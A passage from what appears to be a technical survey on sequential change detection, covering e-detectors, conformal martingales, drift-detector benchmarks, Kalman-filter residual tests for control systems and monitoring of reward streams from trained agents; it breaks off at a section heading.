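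A mixture e-detector found a change in the winning margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose margins varied too much between seasons for a standard model. The analysis assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average was at most −1 before the change. With the expected time to a false alarm (ARL₀) set to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

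A mixture over λ removes the need to know the size of the change. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, studied a mixture of Shiryaev-Roberts-type statistics that detects a rise in the mean of a bounded variable; replacing X with 1 − X makes it detect a fall. As ARL₀ grows, the detector's delay approaches log(ARL₀)/KL_inf, where KL_inf is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence of the post-change distribution from any distribution the operator would accept as healthy. They proved that no detector with the same guarantee can have a smaller leading term in its delay. If the mean changes by Δ, KL_inf is at least 2Δ², which limits the delay even for the least favourable distribution of rewards.

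The operator still has to choose m, and the guarantee fails if a healthy agent's mean reward is below m. If 450 of 500 baseline tasks succeeded, a cautious operator might set m to 0.88 instead of 0.90 to allow for sampling error. If the success rate then falls to 80%, the evidence grows by at most 0.026 per task instead of 0.044, so detection takes about 70% longer.

### Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm

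If operators want a stricter guarantee than a bound on ARL₀, such as at most a 5% chance that a healthy agent *ever* triggers an alarm, they can give the e-processes starting weights that add up to 1 or less. The weighted sum is then an e-process, so by Ville's inequality an alarm threshold of 20 guarantees the 5% limit.

As with any lifetime limit, late changes take longer to detect. Suppose the e-process that starts at task s has weight 1/(s(s + 1)), so that the weights sum to 1. If the agent falls to 80% after 3,000 healthy tasks, the e-process that starts with the change must reach 20 × 3,001 × 3,002, or about 180 million. If its natural logarithm grows by 0.0444 per task, this takes about 430 tasks, compared with about 156 for a threshold of 1,000 on an unweighted e-detector. Each tenfold increase in the healthy period adds about another 104 tasks. The delay is still much shorter than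 with a single e-process that is never restarted, which would need about 2,550 tasks.

Weights that shrink more slowly reduce the penalty, but Saha and Ramdas proved that some penalty is unavoidable. A detector with a lifetime guarantee needs extra evidence of about log T to work equally well for all change points up to T, so its worst-case delay grows without limit as T increases.

### When even the baseline mean is unknown

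Saha and Ramdas also dropped the assumption that the operator can specify m. Their monitor runs a separate e-detector for every distribution that might describe a stream without a change. It uses the smallest of the resulting statistics, so it raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence against all of these distributions. The bound on ARL₀ still holds because, if nothing has changed, one of these distributions is the correct one.

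The monitor was tested with a threshold of 1,000 on 4,000 simulated streams of normally distributed data. The mean rose after 500 observations, and the monitor could estimate the old mean only from the stream itself. For a rise of one standard deviation, the monitor's average delay was 17.3 observations, compared with 28.5 for an earlier method based on repeated confidence intervals and 13.8 predicted by the formula log(ARL₀)/I. For a rise of two standard deviations, the corresponding figures were 5.2, 6.3 and 3.5.

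Not knowing the distributions can add more delay when the data are successes and failures. When a success rate moved from 30% to 50% after about 3,500 observations, a simplified and conservative version with a threshold of 100,000 took a median of 314 observations to detect the change, compared with 132 under the simple law. The exact versions also have to update every e-process they have started, so the computation per observation grows with the length of the stream.

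Very early changes may be impossible to detect. If an agent falls from 90% to 80% after ten tasks, its record soon looks like that of an agent that was always at 80%. Saha and Ramdas turned this into a bound. Suppose a monitor limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to α for every possible stable distribution. If the change comes after T observations, the chance that the monitor ever detects it is at most

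(T × KL(f₀, f₁) + log 2)/log(1/α),

where KL(f₀, f₁) is the divergence of f₀ from f₁. For ten healthy tasks and α = 5%, this is (0.37 + 0.69)/3.0, or about 35%, however long the monitor runs. Baseline data from before deployment are therefore valuable even when they are too few to fix f₀ precisely.

### Conformal martingales and WATCH

Conformal methods use ranks, so they don't need to estimate the baseline distribution. The monitor scores how unusual each observation is, for example by the size of a model's prediction error. It then computes the observation's *conformal p-value*, which is the fraction of scores so far that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

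The monitor then measures the evidence against uniformity. One simple way is to keep a running product and multiply it by 1.5 − p for each new p-value. This factor has mean 1 if p is uniform and exceeds 1 when p is below one half. If errors grow after a change, small p-values become more common and the product rises. The product is called a *conformal martingale*, and Ville's inequality limits its lifetime chance of a false alarm.

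A test of exchangeability responds to any change in the data, including harmless ones. If a hospital's patients become younger and a model predicts at least as well for them, no alarm is needed. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with weighted conformal martingales, which give more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs when the inputs shift. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same and the weights are right, the p-values remain uniform.

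WATCH runs two martingales, one on the inputs alone and one on the prediction errors. When the first detects a shift, WATCH begins to learn the weights with a classifier that distinguishes new inputs from old ones. The second raises the alarm. An alarm without a shift in the inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both martingales have risen, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work.

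Prinster and colleagues tested detection speed on three datasets, with 200 runs each, by changing the relation between inputs and outcomes. They compared WATCH with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often a model's prediction intervals miss the true value. These are the average delays in observations:

| Dataset | WATCH, lifetime false-alarm chance of 1% | Interval tracking, same limit | WATCH, ARL₀ of 20,000 | Interval tracking, same ARL₀ |
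|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the lifetime limit, but under the ARL₀ limit its advantage was small on one dataset and absent on another. An ordinary conformal martingale was as fast as the weighted one throughout. The weights help by preventing needless alarms. In a test where the inputs shifted but the prediction intervals remained reliable, only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm on average.

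The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct, and WATCH has to estimate them. Early versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are always independent, but Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations. They added the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The setting in their experiments satisfies this condition.

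### PITMonitor against standard drift detectors

Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, built PITMonitor, a conformal monitor for models that predict a probability distribution for each outcome. It records where the outcome falls in that distribution as a number between 0 and 1, called the *probability integral transform* (PIT). If a model assigns a 30% chance to values below 12 and the outcome is 12, the PIT is 0.3. A change in the distribution of these numbers means the match between predictions and outcomes has changed, even if the average error has not.

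PITMonitor ranks each PIT among the earlier ones, bets according to a histogram of past p-values, and combines e-processes with the weights 1/(s(s + 1)). Farran set its lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5% and compared it with detectors from the river software library at their default settings. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and drops the older part when the two parts' averages differ too much. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far, and HDDM compares averages using a bound on how far they can vary by chance.

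Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, gradual, or local at first and then expanding in stages. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector found the change without an earlier false alarm, followed by the mean delay:

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local, expanding change |
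|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| HDDM, plain averages | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| HDDM, weighted averages | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |

ADWIN was faster than PITMonitor and less prone to false alarms. ADWIN has no lifetime guarantee on false alarms, so its false-alarm rate would grow on longer streams, but PITMonitor's guarantee brought no visible benefit over 2,500 observations. Part of PITMonitor's delay comes from its weights, which require an e-process that starts at the change to reach about 125 million before it triggers an alarm by itself.

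Using ranks also delays detection, because observations made after a change join the comparison set, so later ones gradually stop looking unusual and the p-values drift back towards uniformity. The signal from a weak change may fade before enough evidence accumulates, especially after a long healthy period. PITMonitor also raises alarms when a model's predictions improve, so the operator has to inspect the histogram to find out whether they got better or worse.

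### A comparison at matched false-alarm rates

Default settings are a poor basis for comparing detectors, because a detector that raises alarms too readily can look fast. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, therefore also adjusted each detector until it gave no false alarms on a set of unchanged streams, then tested it on other streams. Each stream had 20,000 observations, and any change came halfway through. There were four families of ten streams each. In two of them, SEA and STAGGER, the rule linking inputs to labels changed. In the third only the inputs changed, and in the fourth nothing changed.

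At default settings, DDM raised an alarm on 80% of the unchanged streams, and no setting that Oda tried eliminated these false alarms. The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in the SEA streams. ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA changes but had detected every kind of change almost without fail in Farran's test, so its ranking evidently depends on the stream.

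Oda's own method trains two classifiers to distinguish a recent window from a reference window. One uses only the inputs and the other uses inputs and labels, so the difference between them measures how far the rule itself has changed. The method had no false alarms in 40 runs and missed no changes, with delays of 500 to 1,650 observations. With only 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

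Oda also reimplemented WATCH, which detected the abrupt STAGGER changes in only 34 to 51 observations. However, it missed three of five SEA changes and raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold tried, up to 10,000. This should almost never happen with valid p-values. Oda attributes the failure to unstable weight estimates. The original WATCH software might do better, but the result illustrates how a guarantee that assumes correct weights can fail when a classifier estimates them.

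Monitors that need outcomes also detect changes later when those outcomes are delayed. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, detecting a changed rule took 2,300 observations instead of 1,300, and with a delay of 2,000 it took 3,300. The delays did not affect detection of changed inputs.

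## Control systems: testing the residuals of a state estimator

The monitors in the previous section had to learn normal behaviour from data. Operators of robots, aircraft and chemical plants can often start from something better, the equations that the controller's designers wrote to describe how the machine responds to commands. A monitor can use these equations to predict each sensor reading and then test the *residual*, the difference between the reading and the prediction.

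### Why raw readings mislead

A CUSUM on raw sensor readings would mostly detect changes that are not faults, such as a tank getting hotter because the controller has turned up the heater, or a robot's joint angle changing because the robot is moving. Successive readings are also correlated. If a disturbance keeps 95% of its size from one reading to the next, the average of many readings has about 39 times the variance it would have if the readings were independent. A threshold that assumes independence will therefore give far too many false alarms.

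Feedback causes the opposite problem, because a controller that compensates for a fault also removes it from the readings. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees low, the thermostat heats the room two degrees too much, and the reading stays at the set point. In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) simulated a hovercraft that had to pass through five points while its left motor delivered 20% less thrust. When they replayed the commands from a healthy run, the craft was visibly off course after the second point. With the feedback controller switched on, it reached all five.

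The fault still shows in the relation between commands and motion, because the faulty hovercraft needs more left thrust than a healthy one to follow the same path. A monitor must therefore use the commands as well as the readings.

### Predicting each reading

The *Kalman filter* is the standard method of prediction. In the linear model that Murguia and Ruths use, the machine has a state xₙ, receives a command uₙ and produces sensor readings yₙ:

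xₙ₊₁ = F xₙ + G uₙ + noise, and yₙ = C xₙ + noise.

The filter keeps an estimate x̂ₙ of the state, from which it predicts the reading C x̂ₙ. It then uses the residual to correct the estimate:

rₙ = yₙ − C x̂ₙ, and x̂ₙ₊₁ = F x̂ₙ + G uₙ + L rₙ.

The *gain* L determines how much weight the filter gives a new reading relative to its prediction. Kalman's choice of L minimises the variance of the estimation error. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the residuals are independent, with mean zero and a known covariance matrix Σ. Intuitively, if past residuals helped predict the next one, the filter could have used them to make a better estimate.

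The commands do not affect the residuals of a healthy machine. Subtracting the filter's equation from the machine's shows that the estimation error eₙ = xₙ − x̂ₙ follows

eₙ₊₁ = (F − LC) eₙ + noise,

in which uₙ has cancelled. The controller can thus be a neural network or anything else, as long as the filter receives the commands that the machine receives. Some faults do make the commands matter. According to *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026), a change in one of the system's parameters adds a term to the residual that depends on past inputs. A weakened motor, for example, leaves little trace while it is idle.

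### A CUSUM on squared residuals

Murguia and Ruths combine the residuals of m sensors into one number,

zₙ = rₙᵀ Σ⁻¹ rₙ.

With one sensor, z is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. With m sensors, it is a sum of m such squares, adjusted for correlation between the sensors. On a healthy machine, z has a *chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom*, the distribution of the sum of the squares of m independent standard normal variables, with mean m and variance 2m.

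Since the distribution of z after a fault is usually unknown, Murguia and Ruths feed z itself into a CUSUM instead of a log-likelihood ratio:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ − b),

where the constant b must be larger than m. The average step on a healthy machine is m − b, and if this is positive the sum climbs to any threshold without a fault. Murguia and Ruths proved that b > m is enough to keep the mean square of W bounded, even if the monitor never resets after an alarm.

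Setting b too large hides faults. A fault that shifts the mean residual by a vector μ raises the mean of z by μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and the sum climbs steadily only if this increase exceeds b − m. Murguia and Ruths therefore advise choosing b close to m.

Once b is fixed, the false-alarm rate the operator will accept, 1/ARL₀, determines h. The Markov-chain method described earlier gives this rate for any h because the healthy distribution of z is known.

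They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with a heat exchanger. Sensors measure the product's concentration and temperature and the temperature of the water jacket, so m = 3. In runs of 5,000 readings without resets at the threshold, the sum grew without limit when b was 5% below m and stayed bounded when it was 5% above. With resets, the false-alarm rates were:

| b | Target 25% | Target 10% | Target 2% |
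|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 20.4% (h = 1.03) | 9.0% (h = 3.96) | 2.0% (h = 12.3) |
| 3.45 | 20.1% (h = 0.69) | 8.9% (h = 3.37) | 1.8% (h = 10.0) |
| 6.00 | not attainable | 9.5% (h = 0.25) | 2.0% (h = 4.10) |

With b = 6, no threshold gives a rate of 25%, because z exceeds 6 in only 11% of healthy readings. Most of the shortfall in the 25% column probably comes from the reset. The procedure skips one reading after each alarm, which raises the average interval between alarms from four readings to five.

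The target false alarm rates are much too high for most uses. If the sensors report ten times a second, a 2% rate means a false alarm every five seconds.

### One reading, a window or a running sum

The more common *chi-squared test* raises an alarm when z for a single reading exceeds a limit α. For the reactor, α = 9.83 gives a 2% false-alarm rate. With one sensor and α = 9, the test is Shewhart's three-standard-deviation chart applied to residuals. Like that chart, it is slow to detect small shifts because it treats each reading separately.

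Suppose one of three uncorrelated residuals shifts by one standard deviation and stays there, and ARL₀ is 1,000 readings. The chi-squared test needs a threshold of α = 16.3 and takes about 190 readings on average to detect the shift. For a CUSUM with b = 3.5, a diffusion approximation gives an average of roughly 45 readings.

The disadvantage of squaring is that it discards the sign of the residual. An operator could instead run six ordinary CUSUMs, an upper and a lower sum for each sensor, with k = 0.5 and the same combined ARL₀. By Siegmund's formula, these would detect the shift in about 14 readings. The squared version is more useful for faults that affect several sensors in an unforeseen pattern, or that make the readings noisier without shifting their mean.

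*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies a test between these two, which adds up the last ℓ values of z. On a healthy machine the total has a chi-squared distribution with mℓ degrees of freedom, so the threshold can be calculated exactly. For example, a fault might shift the residuals of three sensors by one standard deviation each. If each test's limit is set so that healthy data exceed it 0.1% of the time, a single faulty reading exceeds its limit with probability 2.7%, so 20 of them have a 42% chance of setting off at least one alarm. A window containing the same 20 readings exceeds its own limit about 86% of the time. However, neighbouring windows share most of their data, so false alarms come in clusters and ARL₀ is longer than the 1,000 readings expected from a 0.1% rate.

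All these tests are designed to detect faults. An attacker who knows the detector and can alter the sensor data can keep the test statistic below the threshold, so a monitor limits the harm an attacker can do but can't prevent all of it.

### How the filter absorbs a sensor bias

The delays above apply when the shift in the residual lasts. A constant sensor error usually doesn't produce a lasting shift of the same size, because the filter corrects its estimate towards the false readings and then predicts them.

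Take one sensor that suddenly reads too high by δ. The first residual rises by the full δ. But the filter adds Lδ to its estimate at every step, so the average estimation error now follows

eₙ₊₁ = (F − LC) eₙ − Lδ,

which settles at −Lδ/(1 − F + LC). The mean residual is C times this error plus δ, so it settles at

δ(1 − F)/(1 − F + LC).

With F = 0.95 and LC = 0.3, this is 0.05/0.35, or one seventh of δ. The mean residual falls from δ at the first faulty reading to 70% of δ at the second, 51% at the third, 16% at the tenth and 14% in the long run. The information per reading is proportional to the square of the mean residual, so it falls about 49-fold.

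For a bias of one residual standard deviation, the upper CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would detect the change in about 10 readings if the residual stayed shifted. When the estimator absorbs most of the bias, the remaining shift of 0.14 is well below k, and the average delay is about 300 readings. A chart tuned to the smaller shift, with the same ARL₀, still takes about 160.

A large bias is easiest to detect before the filter has absorbed it. If the bias is three standard deviations, the first three faulty readings supply about 7.9 units of evidence on average, more than the threshold of log 1000 ≈ 6.9 used earlier. After the filter has settled, each reading adds only 0.09, so the monitor tends to detect such a fault either at once or much later. A bias that grows slowly never produces the initial jump in the residuals.

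The squared CUSUM is affected more. With one sensor and b = 2, the sum climbs steadily only if the mean residual exceeds one standard deviation. Because the estimator absorbs most of the bias, the bias itself would have to exceed seven standard deviations.

Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, measured the effect in 5,000 simulations of a slowly varying system. They compared the Kalman filter with an observer whose gain is zero, which runs the model forward from the commands alone and so cannot absorb anything. The table gives the percentage of faulty readings that each test flagged, with false alarms on about 1% of healthy ones:

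| Test | Step fault | Slow drift | Sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, single residuals | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Kalman filter, window of about 100 | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.8% |
| Kalman filter, window of about 2,000 | 75.0% | 36.6% | 85.2% |
| Zero gain, single residuals | 79.6% | 61.5% | 1.0% |

After a step fault, the single-residual test on the Kalman filter was hardly better than chance over the whole faulty period, but it raised its first alarm on the first faulty reading because the residual peaked before it fell. Zhou and Zhu regard the fall as undesirable because the test returns to normal while the fault continues. The test still suits an operator who acts on the first alarm, provided that the system records the alarm and nobody dismisses it as a glitch when the next readings look normal.

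Setting the gain to zero does not solve the problem in every case. With zero gain, the test did no better than chance on the sine-wave fault, the residuals are correlated, and the estimate drifts away from the true state if the machine is unstable.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes partial remedies used in robotics. One is a *gate*, which rejects readings whose z is too large. A gate keeps a large fault out of the estimate, but a small bias passes through and the filter absorbs it. Moving averages of z can reveal slow degradation. The book also suggests adding the suspected bias to the filter's state so that the filter estimates it. The residual then returns to normal, so the operator has to monitor the estimated bias instead.

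This works only if something distinguishes the bias from a real change in the state. When F = 1, as for the position of a vehicle that stays where it is unless commanded to move, the formula gives no residual. A position sensor that reads a metre too far gives the same readings as an accurate sensor on a vehicle a metre further on. Detecting the bias then requires a second sensor or a known landmark.

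### Model error looks like a fault

The false-alarm rates above depend on Σ, which engineers calculate from a model that is never exactly right. With three sensors and b = 3.15, if the true residual covariance exceeds the assumed one by more than 5%, the mean of z exceeds b and the CUSUM climbs towards an alarm on a healthy machine. Raising b widens this margin, but a fault must then be larger before the sum starts to climb.

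An error in the assumed covariance matters more as data accumulate. *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors* (Quartararo and Langel, 2022) examines a navigation monitor that adds up every z since the start and compares the total with a chi-squared limit. With eight measurements at a time and a target false-alarm probability of one in 10,000, assuming a covariance 4% too small raised that probability about a hundredfold. Assuming one 4% too large cut it about a thousandfold, which makes real faults harder to detect. By a normal approximation, changes this large appear after roughly 250 readings. The effect of a wrong covariance on the total grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the total's random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

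The design therefore limits how far back the monitor looks. It runs a one-reading test alongside tests over windows of several lengths and divides the permitted false-alarm probability equally among them. In simulations of a satellite navigation receiver combined with motion sensors, it reliably detected faults once the position error had reached only tens of metres.

A wrong model can also shift the mean residual. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) notes that unmodelled disturbances and changes in system parameters bias the residuals, just as outside interference with a cable does. A test of the mean residual cannot distinguish these causes. The effect of a wrong parameter depends on the commands, so a model that fits the baseline data may fail when a controller starts to move the machine in new ways.

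Model error can delay detection as well as cause false alarms. *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) compared a Kalman filter and CUSUM with a data-driven method on a simulated power grid in which an attack falsified one measurement by a growing amount. The CUSUM detected the attack more slowly than the data-driven method. The paper attributes the delay to an inaccurate noise covariance, but the same delay would occur if the Kalman filter absorbed the growing error into its state estimate.

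If the noise isn't Gaussian, z doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution even when Σ is right. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) derives thresholds for that case.

### When parts of the estimator are learned

The residual test remains valid when the controller is learned, but may become invalid when the filter is. Developers typically train learned filters to estimate the state accurately, which doesn't ensure that the covariance they output is correct.

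Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Schur-Neural KF*, tested this on a simulated vehicle that measures its distance and direction to three beacons. They compared the conventional *extended Kalman filter*, the usual version for nonlinear systems, with three filters that add corrections from a neural network. The first, the Schur-Neural filter, keeps its corrected covariances mathematically consistent with one another, the second drops that constraint, and the third corrects the gain directly. All four filters relied on the false assumption that disturbances to the vehicle's motion were uncorrelated with the sensor noise.

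Kim and colleagues first checked a two-dimensional part of the residual on healthy runs, where z should average 2 and exceed its 99% limit in 1% of readings. They then tested the full residual, again with a nominal 1% limit, on runs in which large direction errors occurred at random in about a tenth of the readings:

| Filter | Mean z, healthy runs | Healthy runs: readings over the limit | Runs with faults: false-alarm rate | Faults detected |
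|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schur-Neural | 1.95 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 94% |
| Learned, no consistency constraint | 1.33 | 0.2% | 6.8% | 69% |
| Learned gain | 1.42 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 81% |
| Conventional | 1.49 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 84% |

On healthy runs, every filter except the Schur-Neural one overstated its uncertainty and so raised fewer alarms than intended. In the runs with faults, all four gave false alarms more than 1% of the time, probably because a missed fault corrupts the estimate and makes later healthy readings look wrong. A threshold taken from the chi-squared table would therefore have produced fewer false alarms than the operator expected in some runs and more in others. Even with a threshold set on healthy recordings, the operator could not have predicted the false-alarm rate after a fault.

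Some learned filters provide no covariance to test. KalmanNet uses a neural network to choose the gain and represents the noise only implicitly in the network's weights. In *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) add a second network that uses KalmanNet's residuals to estimate whether the filter is still reliable. They argue that an ordinary change detector would raise needless alarms, because KalmanNet tolerates moderate changes in the system. Their detector learns from examples of changes, and they tested it on the same types of change it was trained on, so its response to an unforeseen fault is uncertain. When it detects a problem, it triggers retraining to reduce the filter's residuals. If the cause is a faulty sensor, retraining could absorb the fault even more thoroughly than a fixed filter would, so the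 operator should investigate the alarm before the filter adapts.

A network can also learn to produce a residual that doesn't fade. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) trains one recurrent network per sensor to reproduce that sensor's fault signal and ignore faults in the others. The errors were small in 1,000 test cases with faults in the first sensor, the second, or both. The method relies on training data that represent the faults of interest.

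Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, do without a model of the machine altogether. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 wherever the machine is unsafe, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If such a function exists, a machine that starts in state x₀ has at most a B(x₀) chance of ever becoming unsafe. When developers learn B from data, the condition on its average may fail in deployment. The monitor tests this condition with an e-process, multiplying its evidence at each step by

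1 + λ(B(xₙ₊₁) − B(xₙ)),

where λ, the size of a bet that B will rise, can be anything from 0 to 1/B(xₙ). As with the bets on rewards in the previous section, an alarm at 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α, here per episode.

This guarantee doesn't require Gaussian noise or a known Σ, but it does require measurements of the state, and it applies to each episode separately. At α = 1%, a robot that completes 1,000 episodes a day could average up to ten false alarms daily. A true alarm means the certificate no longer fits the machine's behaviour, which can happen while the machine is still far from danger.

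## Reward streams: detecting that a trained agent performs worse

Testing residuals requires a model of the machine, and testing a barrier certificate requires measurements of the machine's state. An operator who has neither can often still record the agent's rewards. Monitoring rewards requires no knowledge of the environment or the policy, so it also works for an agent that somebody else built. Rewards also measure performance directly, which is usually what the operator cares about.

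The running example uses the simplest kind of reward, one success or failure per task. Robots and other controllers typically receive a reward at every step, and these rewards are much harder to monitor. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a two-dimensional cheetah earns rewards for running fast. Rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps, and both their variance and the strength of the correlation changed during an episode. The rewards were therefore neither independent nor identically distributed, although nothing was wrong with the agent.

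### What correlation does to a CUSUM

The simplest dependent stream is *first-order autoregressive*, meaning that each reward's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation plus independent noise. Consecutive rewards then have correlation φ, rewards two steps apart have correlation φ², and so on.

The sum of n independent standardised rewards has variance n. Correlated rewards tend to be high together and low together, so their sum varies more. Over a long stretch, the variance per reward approaches

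1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.5 this *long-run variance* is 3. The sum thus varies as if the standard deviation were √3 ≈ 1.73 times the one the operator measured. By the rule for a wrong σ given earlier, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 behaves like one with k = 0.289 and h = 2.89. Siegmund's formula, with b = 2.89 + 1.17 ≈ 4.05, gives

ARL₀ ≈ (e^2.34 − 2.34 − 1)/0.167 ≈ 42,

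compared with 938 for independent rewards. The 42 is a rough figure, because the formula's correction for overshoot assumes independent steps, but a monitor that should give one false alarm in 940 observations will clearly give one every few dozen. Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces ARL₀ to about 200.

*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes two usual remedies. One is to keep the original stream and allow for the correlation when setting the chart's limits. Here the operator would have to raise h from 5 to about 13 to restore the ARL₀ of 938. By the same approximation, the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift would then rise from 10 observations to about 25.

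The other remedy is to predict each reward from the previous one and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors, which are independent if the model is right. But the predictions soon adapt to the change, so while the first error after a shift contains the whole shift, each later one contains only a fraction 1 − φ of it, which here is half. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the lasting shift is 0.58 standard deviations, and a CUSUM tuned to that size again takes about 25 observations to detect it.

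The two remedies give the same delay because correlated rewards contain less information about a change in their mean. The information number falls from 0.5 to 0.167 per observation, and no method of charting can recover the difference. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) studied monitors that use the exact likelihood ratio of an autoregressive stream, with known parameters before and after the change. CUSUM did slightly better than Shiryaev-Roberts by Pollak's measure of delay.

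There are also formulas for the run lengths. Larsen and colleagues cite a formula that Johnson and Bagshaw published in 1974 for the ARL₀ of a CUSUM on a first-order autoregressive stream. Han and Tsung derived approximations for a wider class of streams in *Run Length Properties of the CUSUM and EWMA Schemes* (2009). All of this work assumes that the dependence is the same throughout the stream, but it changes within an episode because an agent that is getting up to speed produces different rewards from one already running.

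### Weighting the steps of an episode

Greenberg and Mannor treat each episode as one observation, a vector X of T rewards. The rewards within an episode may depend on one another in any way, but the episodes must be independent. The operator estimates the mean vector μ and the T × T covariance matrix Σ from reference episodes recorded while the agent was working properly.

Suppose a fault lowers every reward by the same amount ε. If X is normally distributed, the log-likelihood ratio of one episode is

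−ε **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) − ½ε² **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. The data enter this expression only through the weighted sum

s = **1**ᵀΣ⁻¹X,

and the ratio rises as s falls, whatever the value of ε. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests, states that no test with the same false-alarm probability has a better chance of detection than one that applies a threshold to the likelihood ratio. A threshold on s is therefore optimal for every size of fault at once, so for a single test the operator doesn't have to guess how bad the degradation will be.

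If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's weight is 1 divided by its variance. Take an episode of two steps whose rewards have variances 1 and 100. A fault that lowers both by ε lowers their plain total by 2ε. The total has a standard deviation of √101 ≈ 10, so the fall is only 0.2ε standard deviations. The weighted sum is

s = X₁ + X₂/100,

which falls by 1.01ε and has a standard deviation of √1.01 ≈ 1.005. That is a fall of about 1.005ε standard deviations, five times as many.

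Greenberg and Mannor express this advantage as a *power gain*,

G² = (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)(**1**ᵀΣ**1**)/T²,

which here is 1.01 × 101/4 ≈ 25.5. A single test on the plain total would need about 25 times as many episodes to detect a small fault equally reliably. The gain is 1 when all rewards are independent with equal variances, and it grows as the eigenvalues of Σ become more unequal.

Weighting the rewards also shortens the delay of a CUSUM. With ε = 1 and an ARL₀ of 938 episodes, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 10 episodes for the weighted sum and 110 for the total. The operator would do better to ignore the second reward than to give it equal weight.

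Real rewards are rarely normally distributed, but s keeps some of its advantage. Greenberg and Mannor proved that, as the number of episodes in a test grows, the weighted sum s is at least as powerful as the plain mean for detecting small uniform faults, whatever the distribution. However, s may not be the best possible test when rewards aren't normal.

### Faults that affect only part of an episode

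Many faults lower some rewards more than others. When Greenberg and Mannor changed gravity, body mass or the cost of movement in HalfCheetah, some changes lowered rewards fairly evenly across the episode, while others lowered them mostly in certain parts of it.

For the uneven faults they derived a *partial-degradation test*, which assumes that a fraction p of the steps have each lost ε, though which steps is unknown. The operator sets p in advance. The exact likelihood-ratio test would have to search every possible subset of steps, but a simpler statistic approximates it when ε is small. To compute this statistic, the monitor calculates the vector Σ⁻¹(X − μ), which has one entry per step, adds up each step's entries across recent episodes, and then sums the lowest pT totals. In the experiments p was 0.9, so the test dropped only the 10% of steps with the highest totals.

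Both tests work poorly when the heavily weighted rewards improve while the others get worse. In the two-step example, if the first reward rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 5, the agent loses 4.9 per episode. That is about half a standard deviation of the total, and a test on plain totals would detect it in time. But the weighted sum rises by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The partial test with p = ½ keeps only the lower of the two entries, which hardly helps, because the second entry falls by only 0.05 after weighting and random variation in the first is twenty times as large.

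Correlation can make this worse. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.5, the weights are in the ratio 95 to −4. The negative weight lets the test subtract noise that the two rewards share, which raises the power gain to about 34. But if a fault lowers only the second reward, s goes up, and the test treats the loss as an improvement.

### Resampling whole episodes to set the threshold

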